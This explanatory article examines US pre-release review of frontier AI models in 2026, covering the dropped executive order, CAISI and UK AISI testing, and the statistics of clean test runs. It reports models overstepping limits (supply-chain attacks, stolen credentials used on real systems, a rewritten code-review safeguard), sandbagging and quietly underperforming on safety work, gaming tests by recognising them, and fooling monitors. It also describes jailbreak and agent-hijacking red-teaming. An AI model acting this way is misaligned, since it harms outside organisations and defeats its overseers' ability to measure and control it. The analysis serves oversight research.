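# Reviewing frontier AI models before release in the United States: the options after the federal review plan was dropped in May 2026

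## The review plan that was dropped and what replaced it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are among the US companies that build them. In a pre-deployment review, someone other than the developer's product team examines such a model before customers or the public get it. The examiner can be a government laboratory, an intelligence agency, a paid auditor or a separate safety team inside the company. The aim is safety assurance, meaning confidence that the release will not cause serious harm, justified in a way that others can check.

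No federal statute requires frontier AI models to be reviewed before release. On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order (a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress) hours before it was due. The order would have given the government a regular role in these reviews.

### What counts as release

Developers often release models in stages, so "before release" can mean several points in time. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off the events of 2026, went through most of these stages. Anthropic's staff had used it for weeks to look for software flaws before the company announced it on 7 April. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic opened a limited preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain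 critical software. These users had up to $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic did not offer general paid access, where anyone with an account can use a model through a website or a programming interface. The widest form of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

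A rule that applies only at public release would not have covered Mythos during the weeks when Anthropic and some 50 organisations were already using it. For an open-weight model, a review at public release is the last chance to act on a bad finding.

Reviewers examine a model mostly by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes giving Mythos capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no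 active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute did not conclude that Mythos could break into a well-defended one. Tests like these assess what a model can do, but the decision to release it is separate, and American developers have mostly made that decision themselves.

### From Biden's reporting duties to Mythos

According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results with the government, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. The order did not give officials the power to block a model's release. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, and his administration then spent a year dismantling Biden's other AI safety efforts, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*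 (2026).

After the federal review plan was dropped, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) continued to test models that companies volunteered. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to share their models with the center, which then had a different name (Feiner, 2026, *Trump signs executive order to review AI models before they're released*).

The mood changed when Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. These were a developer's claims about its own product, though UK AISI's results pointed the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell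 did not wait for outside confirmation. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury on the day of the announcement to warn them.

By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Mythos was probably not the only cause. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) dated one part of the effort, a framework for testing the AI that government bodies themselves use, to before the model's release. But the pace picked up sharply. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced new CAISI testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. (The announcement had vanished from the department's website by 21 May, as Gold and Holmes, in *White House Postpones Executive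 Order On A.I*, noticed.)

The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that models should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media within hours that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

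### What the May draft contained

Most of the draft order dealt with the government's own computer defences, not with reviewing models. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text in full. It includes directives for federal networks, more cybersecurity hiring, and a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding and patching software flaws.

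One section covered review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build two things. The first was a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide which models crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

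The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If so, the company could give federal agencies access for up to 90 days. It could also work with officials to choose trusted partners, organisations that get the model early to find and fix weaknesses before wider release.

In the text, the 90 days end when the model is released to trusted partners. Much of the coverage said they end at public release, which comes later. If the framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had used it, the government would have had access to Mythos before Project Glasswing began.

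### Supporters, opponents and the cancelled signing

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system. Within the administration, a faction that reportedly included Bessent wanted the order signed. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists wanted to go further than the draft, and urged the president in an open letter to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll of Republican voters, released the day after the cancellation, found that 79% supported government testing and 87% supported a power to block models that threaten national security. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, so the results call for some caution, but the majorities are large.

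On the other side, Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop advanced models. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but still attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly signalled that he would not oppose it.

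Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing, in which companies need official consent to release a model even though no law requires it. He feared that this would slow releases and that a later administration could easily make the procedure compulsory. Semafor found that the campaign had sympathisers in the vice president's office and on the National Economic Council, whose director had just compared AI models to drugs awaiting approval. People in the industry also had narrower doubts. They questioned the Treasury's expertise in software flaws and wondered whether sharing a model with the federal government for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments that run their own tests.

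The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already on planes. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Gizmodo, citing Politico, gives a different explanation, that the top chief executives could not come and meant to send deputies. Both explanations may be true. More reporting supports the account of the phone calls, though nearly all of it relies on unnamed officials who may be the same few people.

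Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, two legal scholars who supported the draft, accepted much of the objection in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). A company that takes part releases its models later than one that stays out. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, and CAISI might not have the staff for several 90-day reviews at once. Officials who help choose the trusted partners can also favour some firms over others.

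They replied that without the order, officials would still get access through back channels, on terms set case by case. Kahn noted that the White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while applying less scrutiny to OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5, a model that performed almost as well in tests. Sacks's fear was therefore reasonable, but what he feared had already begun without an order.

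### Voluntary or mandatory, 14 days or 90

Many reports describe the May draft as compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* (2026) says it proposed a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period". Quartz (2026) wrote that developers "would be required" to give officials access, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* also described a 90-day requirement.

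The leaked text does not support this. Under its framework, developers "would be able to" share models, and a separate clause rules out reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The version that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, contains the same clause word for word (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The signed order cut the maximum window from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

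The error probably comes from the negotiations. Tech Policy Press reported that officials had rewritten the draft to forbid mandatory licensing, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that some people were still pushing for a compulsory system before the June signing. The leaked draft did not include such a system.

The range "14 to 90 days", which Feiner credits to the New York Times, has a similar history. Gold and Holmes, reporting for CNN, heard from sources that one version of the order allowed up to 90 days and that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14. The range thus combines the government's maximum with the companies' preference. The leaked text contains no 14-day period and no minimum. It also contradicts the first report of the draft's contents, Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*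 (2026), which gave the period as "at least 90 days".

### What followed, June to December 2026

- 2 June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary window of up to 30 days.
- By 10 July: OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models had both received government nods before wide release, after dealings that featured export-control threats, Axios reported.
- Early August: the administration finalised the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
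- 7 August: many details of the new process remained confidential, wrote Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.
- Late August: a draft order for a self-regulatory body of AI companies stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.
- 29 September: six companies accepted internal and external checks in a voluntary pledge, the White House accord.
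- 13 October: the framework was still unpublished, wrote Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.
- November: press reports gave CAISI a new name, CAISSI.
- Early December: Congress was still debating binding rules.

### Five questions for any review

Asking the same five questions about each arrangement makes it possible to compare even a secret federal benchmark with a company pledge. The May draft is a useful first case because it left so much undecided.

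1. Who sees the model? Under the draft it was federal agencies, with the NSA in the leading technical role, and then the trusted partners. The choice affects what a review can find: CAISI's experts, Kahn noted, do not necessarily have the classified information or the advanced cyber expertise of the security agencies.
2. When do they see it? Up to 90 days before partners did, with no minimum, so a company that handed its model over the day before would have kept to the text.
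3. What do they test? Cyber capabilities alone. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or was prone to deceive its users, lay outside the benchmark.
4. Who learns the result? Officials would share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark was classified, and there was no provision for telling the public anything.
5. What happens if the model fails? The draft had no clause on this. A developer could have read the government's findings and released the model anyway, unless officials talked it out of doing so or reached for powers under some other law, such as the export controls they later used against Anthropic.

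## What testing before release can and cannot show

A full review, which covers more than the cyber benchmark in the May draft, has five steps. Reviewers obtain the model, measure its dangerous capabilities, try to break its safeguards, observe how it behaves without supervision, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrates these steps well because the company published its own results and those of two outside testers, UK AISI and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models.

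### The steps of a review

Test results depend on which version of the model the reviewers get. Developers sell a model behind safeguards such as classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous activity and block it. Testing with the safeguards on measures the product, while testing with them off measures what the model would do for someone who got past them. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests with some safety filters disabled to find out what a model can do. Such results do not describe the public product, as UK AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) notes of its own results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*.

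Reviewers also want to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo had three days with a near-final copy of Astra and could see the chain of thought on two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Passing a capability test is much stronger evidence that a model can do something than failing is that it can't. During OpenAI's tests, Astra built a working attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. OpenAI concluded from this and similar results that the model had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability at which the company's rules require safeguards even for internal use. UK AISI then tested Astra on a practice company network where nobody had planted a way in, and Astra found one.

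A model's failure at a task is harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. It may also have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when the company's researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. A capability score therefore shows only the minimum a model can do.

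To test safeguards, people or other models act as attackers. They try to persuade the model to give forbidden help, or they hide hostile instructions in material it reads (prompt injection). In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted hidden instructions 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent and had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be about 65%. Some of OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) account for this by passing the model only if it withstands all n attempts.

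To find out what a model does when left alone with a task, testers mainly either invent a situation that tempts it to break the rules or replay work that people gave to an earlier model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a script meant to keep unreviewed code from going live.

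Replays can be very large. In earlier work on its GPT-5 series, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But replays contain only what people asked an older model, and users may ask a more capable one for different things.

Judging the risk requires comparing test results with a standard, often the previous model. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers intend. This comparison is useful, but a model can improve on its predecessor and still be dangerous.

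Small differences between versions can matter, too. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with practice tasks meant to teach the model to respect limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The model later attacked real systems during a test, and Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

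### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a model fails in some dangerous way at a fixed rate p, and a tester runs it n times without seeing a failure. If the runs are independent, the probability of that clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. So 300 clean runs exclude only failure rates above 1%, and excluding a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs. For a model that people use a million times a day, even a low rate means regular failures:

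| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

To be 95% confident that a model will fail no more than once a day on average, a tester needs three times as many failure-free test runs as the model gets uses in a day.

The second row is a real case from one of Apollo's scenarios, in which Astra labelled data for research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm false data would do. This result is strong but covers only one scenario and one prompt.

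Fitting 300,000 runs into a 30-day federal window would require 10,000 a day, about the pace that Apollo kept up for three days. That pace would be much harder to reach with long autonomous tasks. The runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours each. At 10 hours apiece, 300,000 runs would keep more than 4,000 copies of the model busy for the whole window, and a person or another model would have to check what they had done. The 90 days in the May draft would have allowed three times as many runs, cutting the bound to a third.

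All of this assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are doubtful. Runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. If 100 scenarios were run five times each, and all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the 500 runs would carry only as much information as 100, and the bound would be 3% instead of 0.6%. In less extreme cases, the effective number of runs is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ at 0.5, the 500 runs count as 167.

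Running one scenario 20,000 times doesn't show how a model will behave in scenarios that nobody thought to write. Real use also includes attackers, who search for a rare input that makes the model fail and then use it repeatedly. But testers usually choose hard cases, and finding no failures in those is stronger evidence of safety than finding none in everyday requests.

### UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

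Finding a common failure takes far fewer test runs than ruling out a rare one. During cyber tests, models had already attempted supply-chain attacks on real targets, in which an attacker corrupts software that the victim relies on. UK AISI built a simulation to see whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*).

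They had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 200 turns. In every scenario, Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise against a named target, all earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people Astra dealt with, so nothing touched a real network. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of what happened, were off.

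*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never did so, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Astra created fake identities, sometimes sent harmless contributions first to win trust, and in some runs argued against accurate security reviews. Many runs ended early because Astra could not get past a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

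The wording of the task made a large difference. The original instructions listed the networks that were in scope, and the public internet was not among them. The researchers then added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most trouble in early testing, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. (The 26 of 50 is itself a sign of how failures cluster: 52%, against 29% overall.)

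In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written the message. Vague instructions therefore explain much of the result, but not the four attacks that followed clear instructions.

OpenAI's system card, published on release day, included an earlier round of the same tests, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%). UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then. It made the simulation more realistic and published the higher figure on 28 September, 25 days after the model was released to customers. The two rounds differ in too many ways to show how the added realism affected the rate.

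These results and OpenAI's finding that Astra drew half as many serious flags as Sol can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday coding but worse in an exercise that it cannot solve by permitted means, which seldom happens in everyday coding. A reviewer with only one of the two tests would have ranked the models in the wrong order for the other situation.

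### Models that recognise a test

In the simulations, Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. In one run, it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and treated that as a sign that its surroundings were fake. Souly and colleagues think this suspicion may explain part of the increase from Sol to Astra, but they cannot tell how much.

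A model may also behave well because it has recognised a test, which is more worrying for a release decision. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned.

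That considerably weakens the evidence from the 20,000 clean runs. Discarding half of them would not fix the estimate, because the percentages count only the times the model wrote that it recognised a test, and it may recognise one without mentioning it. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only under test conditions. If a model behaves differently once it recognises those conditions, further clean runs give a reviewer no information about the failure rate in use.

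This is less of a problem when testers replay real work. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned about grading or monitoring at nearly the same rate in replayed tasks and in production. But the chain of thought is becoming less reliable as evidence, because Astra can control what it writes there better than Sol could and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

A case that the earlier tests had apparently missed came to light two months after the release. OpenAI found that Astra had been quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the company's monitors had mostly failed to detect it (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). UK AISI's earlier tests for sabotage of safety research had found no instances.

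### Tests that reached real systems

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cyber exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

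Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

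Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In one the company has since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of simulated runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester tries to provoke such behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Even so, a handful of runs is enough to reveal an 82% failure rate. The earlier audits missed the behaviour because nobody had thought of this scenario, rather than because they had too few runs. Anthropic describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment as an open research problem.

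UK AISI also had an incident in which AI agents under test took sustained action against real people and organisations. The test deliberately gave the agents internet access, and the classifiers were off. Given that set-up, the programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Reviews can therefore cause harm themselves, and every additional agency or auditor that runs a model without its safeguards needs an environment that can contain it.

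### Use before release and changes after it

One of the four models in Anthropic's account was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. A rule that applies at release might never cover such a model. Staff also use models before they are released to customers, as they did with Mythos Preview, and may have them write and run code inside the company's own systems. If a model acts without authorisation there, or an intruder steals it, the harm comes before any release review begins.

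OpenAI changed its internal rules after its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and at first only a restricted group had access. Automated monitors watch all its tool use and alert people who can stop it. OpenAI paused projects that did not comply. These controls apply at the right time, but OpenAI both wrote them and decided whether Astra had met them.

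The product keeps changing after release. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works all day has more chances to act unsupervised than one that a user starts for a single task, even if both run on the same model. A company can also change its safeguards without changing the model.

Monitoring can catch some problems that an earlier review could not, and OpenAI now monitors all public use of Astra with tools. But monitors also make mistakes. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

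Reviewers could ask for a new test after every significant change, but the pace of updates makes that difficult. OpenAI first documented two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documented updated versions of both on 7 October, when a 30-day review of the originals would have been half finished.

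## Testing agreements with government institutes

Testing agreements with government institutes partly avoid the problem of frequent model updates, because the testers keep access after release. Five American companies have such agreements with CAISI, and UK AISI tests some of the same models. All of this testing is voluntary.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

CAISI opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with it in August 2024. Under the terms described in ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the institute would get major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on research into measuring capabilities and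 risks and reducing those risks. The institute also planned to give both companies feedback on safety improvements and to work on recommendations with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 but kept the agreements. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not describe what changed.

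By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include tests of models already released, so the number of reviews before release is probably lower. Meta was not among the five companies, and no law required it to take part.

### How an evaluation works

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both CAISI and the UK AISI a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected. The company also gave them early versions of its safeguards, documents on how these worked and where they were weak, and live scores from its classifiers. Testers could therefore develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly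 strong safeguards, using the scores to see which changes helped.

CAISI's own staff do much of the testing. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's group for studying AI's risks to national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. These arrangements partly answer Kahn's concern that CAISI's experts may lack the security agencies' classified knowledge, but NIST does not report how often those agencies take part.

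The tests cover cyber capabilities, chemical and biological risks, and other national security matters, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI.

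NIST's May announcement does not mention hidden behaviour, such as sandbagging or deceiving users. UK AISI tests for some hidden behaviour, for example in its September simulations of supply-chain attacks.

Little is public about how CAISI scores American models. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the TRAINS Taskforce has not disclosed its benchmarks. CAISI did share its method for comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with other models. It combined the results of nine widely used public benchmarks, in areas such as cybersecurity, coding and mathematics, with an internal test of converting software tools from one programming language to another. A ranking like this mostly measures how capable a model is, and reveals much less about whether someone could use it to cause serious harm or whether its safeguards would stop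 them.

The results go to the developer and the government, and the public has no right to see them. The developer gets feedback, which it can act on or ignore, and the government learns what the models can do and how American companies compare with foreign ones.

### Flaws that government testers found

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. CAISI found two new flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections.

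The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a kind of prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A review that ended on launch day would have missed this attack. One with a tight deadline might also have missed it, since the team at first thought the flaws were harmless.

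UK AISI started working with OpenAI earlier in the products' development. From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

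The two teams met about once a week. When UK AISI got past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the testers tried again. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to changes in products, policy enforcement and classifier training. Towards the end, a universal attack required sophisticated methods, and developing one set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before the attack was ready.

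Anthropic had both institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for dangerous material. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges to escape detection, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to address that whole class of attack. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally. They found some flaws before release and others afterwards.

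These cases are good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws that a developer has missed. They are weaker evidence that developers usually act on such findings, because the detailed accounts come from the companies, which have little reason to publish flaws they decided not to fix. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' blog posts. Neither company reports postponing a release because of what the testers found.

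### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal story that cites unnamed sources. The order's cyber benchmark is classified, so the pause fitted a wider move towards secrecy.

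Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about the reports the same month. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he calls CAISI's experts a trusted resource for leading American developers and praises the center for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The DualChem benchmark had come out eleven days earlier, but Scale published it, and it is a tool for measuring risk rather than a report of CAISI's findings on an unreleased model.

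Some secrecy is sensible, because a report on an unfixed flaw could help attackers, and a detailed account of what a model knows about weapons could help them even after a fix. But OpenAI and Anthropic described their flaws in general terms once they had dealt with them, and CAISI could do the same. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI now tests models but does not publish the results or set national standards.

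### Budget, leadership and the White House

ABC News reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. If CAISI completed its 40 or so evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, it averaged about two a month. At that rate, its current budget comes to roughly $400,000 per evaluation, assuming it spends money on nothing else. Developers released models at the same rate in the busy three-month period that Chilson described. CAISI could have tested each of those models once, but would have had no capacity left for updated versions, older models or Chinese ones.

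CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By October CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

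Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the center. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official explained the move by saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

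A Commerce official gave an earlier starting date, saying that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months before. That would have been around April, before the new testing agreements. Budd's June letter, addressed to Kratsios and Cairncross, fits this account.

Two former government officials then told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could politicize decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that CAISI might change or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money.

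The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership. It neither confirmed nor denied the informal arrangement.

Both news stories rely on unnamed sources, but these include people in the White House, in the Commerce Department and outside government, and their accounts are compatible. The change in reporting lines may be smaller than it sounds, since the commerce secretary also works for the president. It is more troubling combined with the halt to publication. When CAISI published its results, outside researchers could compare them with their own. If officials softened a finding now, the developer might notice, but it would have little reason to complain.

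### British access to American models

UK AISI can do much that CAISI currently cannot. It has about eight times CAISI's funding and still publishes results for named American models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. But it relies on developers for access before release, and it became clear in September 2026 that this access also depends on the US government.

*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic left UK AISI out of a model's pre-release evaluation for the first time. One possible reason was the recent incident during UK AISI's own cyber tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations.

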